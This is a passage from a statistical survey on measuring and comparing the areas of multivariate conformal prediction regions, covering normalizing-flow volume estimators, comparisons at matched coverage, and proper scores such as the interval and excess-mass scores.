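At twenty dimensions, about two runs in three would have no draws land in the region, giving a volume estimate of zero. Meyer and Xu stop at ten dimensions for this reason. On real data they also replace the box with an enlarged ellipsoid, so that fewer draws fall outside the region. The box or ellipsoid has to enclose the whole region, because the estimate leaves out any part that lies outside it.

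The alternative is to reduce the number of values being predicted. In *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested their method on simulated global rainfall maps of 96 by 192 values. To make the volumes measurable, they first reduced each map to between two and four numbers, such as the averages of the two hemispheres or the rainfall in Miami and Key West. The resulting volumes apply only to forecasts of those numbers, not of the full map.

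The regions of Yang and colleagues are unions of ellipsoids, so measuring their volume doesn't require a box. One picks an ellipsoid at random, with probability proportional to its volume, draws a point uniformly inside it, and counts how many of the ellipsoids contain that point. The union's volume is the sum of the ellipsoids' volumes times the average of one over that count. Every draw lands in the region, and with 30 ellipsoids and 10,000 draws the relative error is at most 5.4 percent in any number of dimensions.

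### Measuring through a normalizing flow

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that turns simple noise, usually a standard normal vector z, into a draw y from the predicted distribution. Near each z, it stretches or squeezes space by a computable factor, the absolute determinant of the network's matrix of partial derivatives. An evaluator can use this factor to measure a region in the noise space, where shapes are simpler.

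CONTRA, the method of Fang and colleagues, starts from a ball:

1. Run the flow backwards on each calibration outcome to find the noise vector that would have produced it, and record that vector's distance from the origin.
2. Take the distance in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the radius r. The prediction region is whatever the flow makes of the ball of radius r.
3. For a new case, draw B points uniformly from the ball and compute the stretch factor at each one.
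4. Multiply the ball's volume by the average stretch factor.

Every draw contributes to the estimate. The relative error is the standard deviation of the stretch factor divided by its mean and by √B, where B is the number of draws. A flow that only shifts and rescales has a constant stretch factor, so a single draw gives the exact volume. A flow whose stretch factor varies more needs more draws, and the number can still rise steeply with dimension. For example, if the logarithm of the stretch factor were normal with a variance of 0.25 per dimension, 1,000 draws would give a relative error of 2.5 percent in two dimensions, 11 percent in ten and 38 percent in twenty.

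English and Lippert (2025), in *JAPAN*, define the region differently, as all outcomes whose density under the flow is at least a threshold τ, which they set from the calibration cases. In the noise space this region can have any shape, so they estimate its area by importance sampling:

1. Draw N noise vectors from the standard normal distribution and push each one through the flow to get an outcome.
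2. Compute the flow's density at that outcome.
3. Record one divided by the density if the density is at least τ, and zero otherwise.
4. Average the N recorded numbers.

The flow samples points in proportion to its density, and weighting each point by the inverse of that density makes every unit of area inside the region count equally. English and Lippert write the weight equivalently as the stretch factor divided by the density of the noise.

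Two regions can have the same coverage but different areas, even when the flow is perfect. For example, the flow y₁ = z₁ and y₂ = exp(z₁) × z₂ gives a funnel that widens to the right, with stretch factor exp(z₁). CONTRA's 90 percent region comes from the ball of radius 2.15 and has area 24.6. The density threshold gives the smallest 90 percent region, with area 16.6. CONTRA's region is larger because the ball ignores the stretching and so includes parts of the wide end of the funnel where outcomes are sparse.

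Importance sampling loses much less accuracy than sampling from a box as the dimension grows. For the standard normal distribution in the table, 50,000 draws give an error of 0.4 percent in two dimensions, 0.8 percent in ten and 1.1 percent in twenty. At the 99 percent level, the same precision takes about five times as many draws, because more of the area lies where the flow rarely generates points.

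An overconfident flow makes that problem much worse. Suppose a two-dimensional flow's standard deviations are half what they should be. Calibration then lowers τ until the 90 percent region contains 99.99 percent of the flow's own distribution. Half of the region's area receives only 1 percent of the draws, and the error with 1,000 draws rises from 2.6 to 34 percent. CONTRA's estimator avoids this because it spreads its draws evenly over the ball.

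### Units

Areas can only be compared when they are in the same units. Yang and colleagues report volumes from 0.0002 for four rainfall averages to 147 for an interval of bicycle rentals, and an average over such datasets would be meaningless. Changing from kilometres to metres multiplies every area by a million but doesn't change the ratio between two methods' areas for the same task. Fang and colleagues report an average area of 0.00871 for their 90 percent regions for taxi drop-offs in New York. If the unit is a square degree, as the longitude and latitude data suggest, that is about 82 square kilometres.

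Taking logarithms can reverse a ranking of regions by size. The interval from 1 to 4 is shorter than the interval from 2 to 6, but on a logarithmic scale it is longer (1.39 against 1.10). Rescaling the data can also change the regions a method produces. Circles drawn in degrees become ellipses in kilometres, and their areas will differ from those of the regions the same method would draw from data in kilometres.

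A reported area should also come with its nominal level. For a normal distribution, the 90 percent region has 3.3 times the area of the 50 percent region. Priedhorsky and colleagues summarise their precision as 900,000 square kilometres without giving a level in that summary.

### Averages, infinite regions and volume ratios

One very large region can dominate the mean area. If 999 regions have area 14.5 and one has area 1,000,000, the mean is 1,014, the median is 14.5 and the geometric mean is 14.7.

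On river flow data from four sites, English and Lippert found that one elliptical method had a mean volume of 4,939 with a standard deviation of 4,176 over 25 random splits of the data. In another experiment on the same data, one method's mean volume was more than 10¹⁷, while the means of all the others lay between 690 and 134,100. They trace some of the very large volumes to methods that divide by the output of a second model, which can be close to zero. One unusually large run also raised the average for a variant of their own method that ignored the inputs.

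For a method based on quantile regression, they report a mean of 1,181 and a spread of 9,536 over the 25 splits, but the second figure cannot be the standard deviation over splits that its label implies. The standard deviation of 25 non-negative numbers is at most five times their mean, and 9,536 is about eight times 1,181. The figure may describe the spread over individual test cases, or it may be a mistake. Fang and colleagues ran a similar method on the same data and found a mean of 1,268 with a standard error of 66.5 over 20 splits, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 300.

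The theory of optimal regions uses the mean, since expected area is proportional to the type II error rate. The median resists outliers, but it would not change if the largest 40 percent of a method's regions were replaced by the whole plane. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the areas, is a reasonable compromise when areas span several orders of magnitude, but a single empty region or a single Monte Carlo estimate with no hits makes it zero. A careful report gives the mean, the median and the number of infinite regions.

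A comparison needs a rule for infinite regions before it starts. English and Lippert left one volume blank because it was infinite, and a reader who ranks only the remaining numbers would overlook the worst result. Clipping regions to a map or a box keeps the numbers finite, but it favors the methods with the largest regions. On a map of 10 by 10 units, the uninformed forecaster's circle of area 144.7 would count as less than 100. Clipping can also go unnoticed. Kernel scores like Meyer and Xu's level off far from the data, so if the threshold reached that plateau, the region would have no outer edge and its measured volume would be that of the box.

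The order of averaging also affects the ratio between two methods' volumes. On a protein structure dataset with two outputs, Meyer and Xu's method gives regions with a mean volume of 2.706 at the 90 percent level, compared with 5.258 for an ellipsoid. The ratio of these means is 0.51. Meyer and Xu instead compute the ratio for each of 50 splits and average the ratios, which gives 0.56. The ratio of means gives more weight to the splits where the ellipsoid was very large.

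Volume ratios also look more dramatic in higher dimensions. At the 99 percent level on house sales data, their method's volume is 0.70 times the ellipsoid's with two outputs and 0.08 times with ten. Taking the d-th root, where d is the number of outputs, converts these into ratios per axis of 0.84 and 0.78. The regions with ten outputs are equivalent to ellipsoids about 22 percent narrower in every direction, a much smaller change than "92 percent less volume" suggests. The plain ratio is right when effort grows with volume, as in a search, and the root is better for comparing results across dimensions.

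### Area rank

Area can be measured without choosing a nominal level. As the level rises from 0 to 100 percent, a method produces nested regions of increasing area. The area of the first region to contain the outcome is the area rank. Gravitational-wave astronomers call it the searched area, because it is how much sky a telescope would cover before reaching the source if it started at the most probable patch and worked outwards.

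On a grid, the evaluator sorts the cells from highest to lowest density and counts them until reaching the one that contains the outcome. With a flow, the evaluator can use the same estimators by setting τ to the density at the outcome, or r to the length of the outcome's noise vector.

For the forecasters who draw circles, the area rank is π times the squared distance between the centre and the outcome. The informed forecaster has a mean area rank of 6.28 and a median of 4.36. Both figures are ten times as large for the uninformed forecaster. The overconfident forecaster has the same area ranks as the informed one because it draws the same circles but attaches the wrong probabilities to them. Area rank therefore measures how well a method orders the points on the map, and calibration needs a separate check.

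The share of cases with an area rank of at most a is the coverage the method would reach if every region had area a. For the informed forecaster, 90 percent of area ranks are at most 14.5, the area of the 90 percent circle. When a method's 90 percent regions vary in size, their mean area generally differs from the 90th percentile of the method's area ranks.

Area rank is also noisier than area because it depends on the outcome. In this example its standard deviation equals its mean, so an estimate of the informed forecaster's mean area rank from 1,000 storms has a standard error of about 3 percent. The area of the 90 percent circle is known exactly before any storm arrives.

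## Comparing areas when coverage differs

English and Lippert compared the 90 percent prediction regions of twelve methods on river flow data with four outputs. Dist-Split had the second-smallest mean volume, but its regions contained only 2 percent of the outcomes, which clearly rules it out. A method that covers 87 or 89 percent is harder to judge, because its smaller regions could come from better forecasts or simply from the missing coverage.

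### The price of a percentage point

When a highest-density region shrinks slightly, it loses a thin strip along its edge. The lost coverage is the strip's area times the probability density there. At high confidence levels the density at the edge is low, so a small drop in coverage allows a large drop in area.

For a bivariate normal distribution, the area is proportional to −ln α, where 1 − α is the coverage. Lowering coverage from 90 to 89 percent multiplies the area by ln 0.11 / ln 0.10 = 0.959, a reduction of 4.1 percent. Lowering it from 99 to 98 percent reduces the area by 15.1 percent.

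Raising coverage requires a larger increase in area when errors have heavier tails. Under a bivariate Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which produces occasional very large errors, the outcome falls outside an ellipse with threshold q with probability (1 + q/4)⁻². Setting this probability to α and solving for q gives an area proportional to 1/√α − 1.

| Change in coverage | Area saved, normal | Area saved, Student t |
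|---|---|---|
| 90% to 89% | 4.1% | 6.8% |
| 90% to 87% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| 99% to 98.9% | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| 99% to 98% | 15.1% | 32.5% |

The price also rises with dimension. For ten normal outputs, slipping from 90 to 89 percent saves 10 percent of the volume.

At the 90 percent level with 1,000 test cases, a change of one standard error in coverage corresponds to a change of about 4 percent in area, even for normal errors. An area difference of a few percent therefore means little until the evaluator has matched the coverages closely. Evaluators commonly do this in three ways.

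### Calibrating every method on the same held-out cases

One way to compare areas when coverage differs is to apply conformal calibration to every method with the same calibration set, then measure areas on separate test cases. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) did this for nine methods, all built on the same prediction models. Eight had coverage very close to the nominal level. The ninth, CopulaCPTS, does not follow the standard split procedure, and its coverage varied more.

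This approach sets the sizes without using test outcomes, and it resizes the regions as a user would. But it equalises coverage only on average over calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration cases, a typical deviation in coverage again corresponds to about 4 percent of the area, although part of this cancels when the methods make their large errors on the same cases.

Rounding can also make coverage differ between methods. Suppose one method calibrates on 100 pooled cases and uses the 91st smallest score, for an average coverage of 90.1 percent. Another splits the same cases into four groups of 25 and uses the 24th smallest score in each, for an average of 92.3 percent. If the errors are normal and equally large in all groups, the second method's regions are 19 percent larger on average because of rounding alone. In *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026),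 calibration by group gave intervals 2.6 percent wider than pooled calibration on a concrete dataset, while a level-matched version of the grouped method gave intervals 7.6 percent narrower than pooled calibration.

If the data are not exchangeable, calibration may not give the methods equal coverage. *CoCopula* (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the total solar output of three US power grids and recalibrates the intervals every week. With a target of 90 percent, the calibrated methods' coverage still ranged from 87.6 to 95.5 percent, because forecast errors change with the season and the weather.

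### Reading areas off coverage–area curves

A coverage-area curve shows a method's average area against its empirical coverage as the nominal level varies. The evaluator can then compare methods at the same empirical coverage, even if they reach it at different nominal levels. For example, the methods that Moradi and colleagues tested on the Texas grid include Copula+CQR, which applies the same correction to every hour, and CoCopula, which gives more weight to past hours that resemble the one it is forecasting. Widths are given as shares of the grid's capacity.

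| Method | Target | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula+CQR | 80% | 79.4% | 0.196 |
| Copula+CQR | 90% | 90.4% | 0.251 |
| CoCopula | 80% | 84.0% | 0.180 |
| CoCopula | 90% | 92.8% | 0.262 |

At the 90 percent target, CoCopula's intervals are 4.4 percent wider than Copula+CQR's, but they also cover 2.3 points more. Linear interpolation between CoCopula's two results gives a width of 0.240 at 90.4 percent coverage, which is 4.3 percent less than Copula+CQR needs for the same coverage. This probably overstates CoCopula's width, because width usually rises faster as coverage increases.

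Navrátil, Elder and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Characteristics Curves*, build a version of this curve for intervals by resizing them. For regions, the steps are:

1. For each test case, find the factor by which the region would have to grow or shrink for its edge to reach the outcome.
2. Sort these factors. With 1,000 test cases, the 900th smallest gives 90 percent coverage.
3. Resize all the regions by that factor and average their areas. Repeat for other levels.

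Two forecasters' curves of area against coverage can cross. In the earlier example, the noise has variance 1 in 98 percent of storms and 16 in the other 2 percent. Suppose two forecasters centre their circles correctly, but one uses the same radius for every storm while the other recognises the volatile storms and gives them four times the radius.

| Coverage | Average area, same circle for all | Average area, circle adjusted to the storm |
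|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| 90% | 15.5 | 18.8 |
| 95% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| 98% | 32.5 | 32.0 |
| 99% | 69.8 | 37.6 |

At 90 percent confidence, the forecaster who cannot tell the storms apart has the smaller area, because their circle contains only 14 percent of the volatile storms. At 99 percent, the circle has to contain half of the volatile storms, and its area is almost twice the other forecaster's. Someone who needs 99 percent regions would therefore choose the wrong forecaster if they compared areas at 90 percent.

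A curve of area against coverage compares methods at exactly the same empirical coverage and needs no calibration set. However, each method must be able to produce regions of every size, since a method with only one region per case gives a single point. The curve is also unreliable at high coverage, because with 1,000 test cases the point at 99 percent depends on the ten or so largest factors.

Navrátil and colleagues also point out that an interval's width depends on the quality of the point forecast as well as on the uncertainty estimate. In one of their examples, at a 5 percent miss rate, one model's intervals had an average width of 1.4 and another's 2.6. Constant-width intervals around the same two sets of forecasts needed widths of 2.2 and 1.7. The first model's intervals were therefore 36 percent narrower on average than the constant-width ones, while the second's were 53 percent wider.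 This comparison helps a developer who wants to improve the uncertainty estimates, but someone choosing between finished regions should compare the raw areas.

### Admitting only methods inside a coverage band

The third way is to set a range of acceptable coverage and let only the methods inside it compete on area. It takes no extra computation, and it judges the regions exactly as the methods produced them. English and Lippert use a band from 0.89 to 0.91 for their 90 percent regions. In one experiment, they predicted the heating and cooling loads of buildings (the Energy dataset) with versions of JAPAN and other methods built on a simple linear model. Three of the results, with means and standard deviations over five random splits, were:

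| Method | Coverage | Area | Area scaled to 90%, normal | Area scaled to 90%, Student t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCP | 87% | 124 ± 29 | 140 | 152 |
| NLE | 87% | 129 ± 39 | 146 | 157 |
| JAPAN | 90% | 171 ± 75 | 171 | 171 |

RCP and NLE both produce ellipses. The rule excludes them because their coverage is three points below 90 percent, so it ranks JAPAN first even though JAPAN has the largest area of the three. The last two columns estimate how large the ellipses would be at 90 percent, using the increase in area per point of coverage from above. The three-point shortfall explains between a third and two-thirds of the gap in area between JAPAN and the ellipses. The remaining 13 to 30 units are less than the standard error of JAPAN's mean, which is about 33 (75 divided by √5), so the data cannot rank these three methods.

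The band is also narrow for a dataset of this size. With 154 calibration and 154 test cases per split, the coverage of a correct conformal method has a standard deviation of 3.4 points in one split and 1.5 points when averaged over five. That average would fall between 89 and 91 percent only about half the time.

In their main Energy experiment, English and Lippert used 25 splits, so chance should move average coverage by only about 0.7 points from its expected value of 90.3 percent. RCP covered 86 percent, NLE 87 and JAPAN 88. Random splits keep the cases exchangeable, so some step probably departed from the standard conformal procedure. Strictly applying the coverage band would exclude JAPAN, even though its mean area of 16.3 was the smallest, and select CFRNN, which covered 90 percent with an area of 56.2. CFRNN is clearly worse, since JAPAN would need only 9 to 15 percent more area to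 reach 90 percent coverage.

The rule works better when the test set is larger and the differences are big. In the linear-model version of the experiment, the river flow data had 1,801 test cases per split, and NLE and JAPAN both covered 90 percent. NLE's mean volume was 70 times smaller than JAPAN's, or about 2.9 times smaller per axis. No plausible adjustment for coverage could reverse that ranking, although JAPAN's mean was very unstable, with a standard deviation larger than the mean.

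Even inside the band, higher coverage requires a larger area. For normal errors, a method at 89 percent coverage has an area 8 percent smaller than an equally good one at 91 percent, and for Student t errors the area is 14 percent smaller. *GeoDose-CP* (Sakib, Datta and colleagues, 2026) uses a relative version of the rule and compares widths only if two methods' coverages differ by at most three points. Its method, which predicts changes in vegetation around Australian mines, was 3.8, 4.9 and 11.4 percent narrower than a simpler baseline in three settings and 31.2 percent wider in a fourth. The paper made no comparison in the fifth because the coverages were too far apart. The method's coverage in these settings was 97 to 98 percent. At that level a three-point tolerance is generous, because a 95 percent interval for normal errors is 16 percent narrower than a 98 percent one, which is a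 larger difference than any of the three gains.

*Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) also compares sizes only among methods that meet a coverage requirement. But it allows for uncertainty about both coverage and size, and it keeps every method that could still be the best instead of naming one winner. That would suit the Energy results better than bolding a single method.

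### Matching on the test data

Evaluators should be careful about using test outcomes to match coverage, whichever matching procedure they use. Suppose someone resizes a method's regions until they cover exactly 90 percent of the test cases, then reports their average area on those same cases. If the same scaling factor is used for all 1,000 cases, the reported area is only about 0.2 percent too small on average for normal errors. A coverage–area curve built from test data is therefore acceptable when the test set is large.

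The error grows with the number of resizing factors. If the evaluator resizes separately in 20 groups of 50 cases, the regions will cover exactly 90 percent of the test cases but only 88.2 percent of new cases, and the reported area will be 3.8 percent too small. At the 99 percent level, with ten groups of 100 cases, coverage on new cases will be 98.0 percent and the area 9 percent too small. A more flexible method would look better in such a comparison without being better. To avoid this, the evaluator can set the factors on one half of the test cases, measure coverage and area on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results.

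Choosing the smallest of several calibrated regions can void the coverage guarantee, just as choosing a model by its calibration error does. Suppose we calibrate ten equally good methods with unrelated errors on the same 100 cases at 90 percent. The method with the smallest regions will usually be one whose calibration happened to make them too small, and on average it will cover only about 85 percent of new cases. The loss is smaller with real methods, whose errors tend to be related. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, propose a selection rule that preserves the guarantee.

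*Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) describes two procedures. "Efficiency first" returns the narrowest of the calibrated sets, while "validity first" picks a method on one part of the data and recalibrates it on another. Recalibrating restores the coverage guarantee but leaves fewer cases for each step, as *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) points out. This matters most at 99 percent, where calibration needs the most cases.

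### Paired comparison over splits and datasets

Averages over random splits of the data often come with large standard deviations, because some splits are hard for every method. Comparing the methods within each split removes much of this variation. Here are made-up areas for two methods with matched coverage on the same five splits:

| Split | Method A | Method B | Ratio B/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 110 | 0.917 |
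| 2 | 180 | 163 | 0.906 |
| 3 | 95 | 89 | 0.937 |
| 4 | 240 | 222 | 0.925 |
| 5 | 140 | 127 | 0.907 |

The means are 155 and 142, with standard deviations of 57 and 52. If the samples are treated as unrelated, the difference of 13 has a standard error of 35, which looks like noise. But B is smaller in every split, and the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.918, with a 95 percent interval from 0.902 to 0.934. Published tables like the one for Energy usually give only the separate means and standard deviations, so readers cannot make this paired comparison.

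Navrátil and colleagues use a paired permutation test, which makes no assumption about the distribution of the differences. It swaps the two methods' results at random within pairs and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. With five splits, its two-sided p-value cannot be below 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, even when one method does better on all five.

More splits help only up to a point, because they reuse the same cases. Going from 5 splits to 500 would make the standard error ten times smaller without adding any buildings to the data. That would show which method does better on these buildings, but would be much weaker evidence about other buildings.

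Areas from different datasets cannot be averaged, so *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* ranks its nine methods by region size on each of 13 datasets, with ten runs per dataset. With one of the paper's prediction models, the method that keeps every outcome above a common density threshold had the smallest mean size on 12 datasets and the fourth-smallest on the other, for an average rank of 1.2. Ranking prevents one dataset with enormous volumes from dominating the comparison, but it ignores whether a region is 1 percent smaller or a hundred times smaller than the next.

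To test whether the differences are real, the study first applies the Friedman test to all nine methods together. It then compares each pair with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, using Holm's correction for the number of comparisons. Nine methods make 36 pairs, so at the 5 percent level the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. If one method beats another on all of ten datasets, the p-value is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002, so with ten or fewer datasets this procedure could not find a significant difference between any pair. The study has 13 datasets, but two of them, both on river flows, gave identical median sizes for all nine methods. The test counts these two as separate datasets, although they amount to one.

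### Calibrating first or comparing first

Gneiting and colleagues' rule is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration, which puts calibration before any comparison of areas. Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026), in *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts*, reverse the order. They first compare whole curves, which plot average interval width against the average distance by which outcomes fall outside the interval, and only then calibrate the method they have chosen. They argue that calibration changes which point on the curve a nominal level refers to but does not move the curve, so an evaluator can correct poor calibration afterwards and it need not prevent a comparison.

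In one example from Milanesi and colleagues, the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, but a forecaster wrongly assumes a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. The forecaster's 90 percent intervals are 4.61 wide and cover 97.9 percent of outcomes, while the correct ones are 3.29 wide. This forecaster is poorly calibrated. But both distributions are symmetric around the same centre, so their intervals trace the same curve of coverage against width, and calibration recovers the correct distribution almost perfectly. The overconfident forecaster in the storm example is in the same position, and rejecting it for poor calibration would discard a forecaster that uses all the available information.

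Areas can be compared before calibration only if the user can resize the regions. An engineer with plenty of recent data can compare first and calibrate afterwards. Residents can't resize a hurricane cone, so for them calibration has to come first. Comparing first also assumes enough cases to calibrate on, which is a much stronger assumption at 99 percent than at 90. A single resizing factor cannot fix a method that covers too many slow storms and too few fast ones.

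Recalibrating forecasts before comparing them can change which one scores better. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) compared rain forecasts from HRRR, a conventional high-resolution weather model, and GraphCast-GFS, an AI model. It scored them as issued, then again after recalibrating each on the same data used for scoring. The ranking of the two models sometimes reversed, although for one of the comparisons the differences after recalibration were not statistically significant. Because the recalibration used the scoring data, the second set of scores measures the forecasts' potential, and a user who recalibrated on past data should expect somewhat worse results.

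## Scores that charge for area and misses together

Matching coverage before comparing areas requires either calibration data or regions that the evaluator can resize. Scoring each region by its area plus a penalty for misses avoids the need to match coverage. Each test case then gets one score, and the method with the lowest average ranks first. Whether that ranking is sound depends on how the penalty is set.

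Statisticians want a score to be proper, which means that forecasters get the lowest average score by reporting what they actually believe. Without this property, as Pinson and Tastu (2014) explain in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, forecasters can hedge, meaning that they can improve the score by a trick instead of a better forecast. (For forecasts that consist of an interval and not a whole distribution, the literature often calls the same property consistency.)

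### The interval score

The usual 90 percent interval runs from the 5 percent quantile of the forecast distribution to the 95 percent quantile, so that outcomes fall below it as often as above it. The quantile at level τ is the value that the outcome stays below with probability τ. Scoring this interval comes down to scoring two quantiles, and a proper score for quantiles is well known. For a reported value q and an outcome y, the quantile loss is

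(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y ≤ q, and τ × (y − q) if y > q.

Raising q by a small step increases the loss by 1 − τ times the step when the outcome is below q and reduces it by τ times the step when the outcome is above q. These changes balance on average when the outcome is below q with probability τ, so the true quantile has the lowest average loss.

Now take an interval from l to u, use τ = α/2 for the lower end and τ = 1 − α/2 for the upper end, and add the two losses. If the outcome is inside, the sum is (α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y), which is α/2 times the width wherever the outcome lies. If the outcome is outside, the sum is α/2 times the width plus the distance to the nearer end. Multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score:

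interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside.

The multiplier 2/α is 20 at the 90 percent level and 200 at the 99 percent level. If a forecaster gives tomorrow's temperature a normal distribution with mean 15 degrees and standard deviation 2, the 90 percent interval runs from 11.7 to 18.3 degrees and the 99 percent interval from 9.8 to 20.2.

| Outcome | Score at 90% | Score at 99% |
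|---|---|---|
| 16 degrees | 6.6 | 10.3 |
| 19 degrees | 20.8 | 10.3 |
| 21 degrees | 60.8 | 180.0 |
| Average over all outcomes | 8.25 | 11.57 |

At 21 degrees, the 99 percent interval misses by only 0.85 degrees but receives a penalty of 170. Such misses are so rare that they add only 1.3 to the average over many days. The two columns score different tasks, so the lower average at 90 percent does not mean the 90 percent interval is better.

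Reporting a false interval raises the average score. Halving the width of the 90 percent interval raises it from 8.25 to 12.5, and doubling the width raises it to 13.2.

Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, trace the interval score to Winkler (1972). Other proper scores exist for the same interval, such as those that measure distances on a transformed scale. But Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, among scores built from two quantile losses, only the interval score treats both sides alike and stays the same when the forecast and the outcome shift by the same amount. This result counts two scores as the same if they differ only by a constant factor, an added term that depends only on the outcome, or both. They also note that large forecasting competitions and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub have used versions of the interval score.

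When outcomes are counts, several intervals can tie for the best average score. In an example from Brehmer and Gneiting, the outcome is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the nominal level is 80 percent. The interval from 1 to 2 covers 80 percent of outcomes, and the interval from 0 to 3 covers all of them. Both have an average score of 3, because the extra width adds as much to the score as the misses it prevents would. So a forecaster can get the best score without following a rule such as "report the shortest interval".

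### From intervals to regions

*Beyond Conformal Predictors* (Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström, 2024) gives the interval score as the size of the set plus 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the set. The paper uses the score for intervals. The same formula could be applied to a region on a map, but it would then add an area to a distance, so the result would depend on the units.

The informed forecaster centres circles correctly, and the errors have standard deviation 1 in each direction. Under "area plus 20 times distance", the circle with the lowest average score has radius 1.32 and covers only 58 percent of outcomes. If the unit is a kilometre and the evaluator switches to metres but keeps the factor of 20, the best circle covers almost nothing, because areas grow a million times and distances only a thousand times.

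The remedy is to measure the miss as an area too. If a method draws nested regions, each outcome has an area rank a(y), the area of the smallest region in the family that contains it. For a region of area A, the score is

A + (1/α) × max(0, a(y) − A).

This score is proper, and the argument has two parts. First, hold the family of regions fixed and enlarge A a little. The enlargement costs its full area in every case and saves 1/α times as much in each case that misses, so the average is lowest when the miss rate is α. Second, compare families. The average of max(0, a(y) − A) equals the miss rate of the family's region of area t, added up over all t larger than A. Highest-density regions have the lowest miss rate at every area, so a forecaster does best by drawing them from the true distribution. (The average area rank has to be finite, which fails for distributions with very heavy tails.)

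For intervals that are symmetric around a centre m, the area rank is 2|y − m|, the width of the symmetric interval that just reaches the outcome y. When the outcome falls outside the interval, the excess a(y) − A is twice the distance missed, and the score is the interval score. In the temperature example, an outcome of 21 degrees has an area rank of 12, which exceeds the interval's width of 6.58 by 5.42. Multiplying this excess by ten gives a penalty of 54.2, as before.

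At the 90 percent level the three forecasters score as follows, averaged over all storms:

| Forecaster | Area | Average charge for misses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 14.5 | 6.3 | 20.8 |
| Overconfident | 7.2 | 19.9 | 27.1 |
| Uninformed | 144.7 | 62.8 | 207.5 |

The score ranks the informed forecaster first without requiring matched coverage. The overconfident forecaster's regions have 7.2 units less area, but its penalty for misses is 13.6 higher.

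The area-rank score can also reverse a comparison of areas at matched coverage. In the earlier example with 2 percent volatile storms, the forecaster who draws the same circle for every storm had the smaller average area at 90 percent coverage, but has the worse area-rank score, 38.0 against 27.0 for the one who enlarges the circle for volatile storms. The fixed circle misses most of the volatile storms, often by a wide margin. The score penalizes wider misses more, while coverage counts all misses equally.

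Rockafellar and Uryasev used this formula in 2000 for conditional value at risk, a financial measure of the average loss in the worst cases. By the same mathematics, the informed forecaster's 20.8 is the average area rank of the 10 percent of storms that are hardest to contain. The formula does not seem to have been published as a score for prediction regions.

*Bootstrap prediction regions for daily curves of electricity demand and price* (2024) extends the interval score to regions for a whole day's curve and uses it alongside coverage and width to compare methods. *Ellipsoidal Prediction Regions for Multivariate Uncertainty Characterization* (Golestaneh, Pinson and colleagues, 2017) gives a score for ellipsoids. Each hit counts as 1 minus the nominal level, and each miss as the negative of the nominal level. These values are multiplied by the d-th root of the region's volume, where d is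 the number of outputs, and the score is the absolute value of their average over all cases. Lower scores are better.

That score has a serious fault, because in the long run it is zero for both the uninformed and the informed forecaster. When all regions have the same size, the score equals the d-th root of a region's volume times the gap between empirical and nominal coverage, and in the long run neither forecaster has such a gap. With 1,000 storms, the uninformed forecaster would typically score about 0.09 and the informed one about 0.03, but both scores come only from sampling error. An ellipsoid with no volume also scores zero.

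Golestaneh and colleagues tested the score on 10,000 simulated outcomes in 24 dimensions. The true ellipsoids scored better than ellipsoids with a wrong centre, variance, correlation or scale. All four faults change coverage, so the test did not include a forecaster who is calibrated but uninformative.

### The excess-mass score

A simpler charge is a fixed one for each miss. Meng, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Scoring Functions for Multivariate Distributions and Level Sets*, study the excess-mass score, which goes back at least to Hartigan (1987):

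λ × area − 1 if the outcome is inside the region, and λ × area if it is outside.

The score can be computed from the region and the outcome alone, without a nested family of regions. Each unit of area adds as much to the score as λ misses. Adding a small patch of map to the region raises the average score by λ times the patch's area and lowers it by the probability that the outcome lands there, which is the density times the same area. The patch therefore lowers the average score only where the density is above λ. The region with the lowest average score consists of all points with density at least λ, whatever the nominal level.

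When λ is 0.0159, the density at the edge of the informed forecaster's 90 percent circle, the informed forecaster's average score is −0.67 and the overconfident forecaster's is −0.57. The uninformed forecaster's 90 percent circle scores +1.40, which is worse than the 0 scored by an empty region. At this λ the uninformed forecaster should report an empty region, because their forecast density never exceeds 0.0159, even though the best region for the informed forecaster has 90 percent coverage.

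The same thing happens between storms. For a volatile storm with noise variance 16, the density peaks at 0.0099, so the best region at λ = 0.0159 is empty even for someone who knows the true distribution. Of the two forecasters who differ in how they treat volatile storms, the one with the fixed circle now ranks first, scoring −0.65 against −0.60. Both cover 90 percent, and at equal coverage the excess-mass score compares only average areas.

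The score suits decisions in which covering more area costs money. If a search costs a fixed amount per square kilometre and success has a fixed value, λ is the ratio of the two, and the searcher should skip areas where the chance of success is too low to justify the cost. Meng and colleagues also allow weights that vary over the map, so a square kilometre of coast could count for more than one of open sea. No single λ works for someone who needs a 90 percent region for every storm.

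Meng and colleagues derive the excess-mass score by decomposing the quadratic score, which evaluates a whole forecast density. For a density f, the quadratic score is the integral of f² over the map minus twice the density at the outcome. Integrating the excess-mass score over all values of λ gives exactly half the quadratic score. An evaluator who cannot settle on a λ can therefore score the whole density, if the forecaster supplies it.

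### The shortest interval

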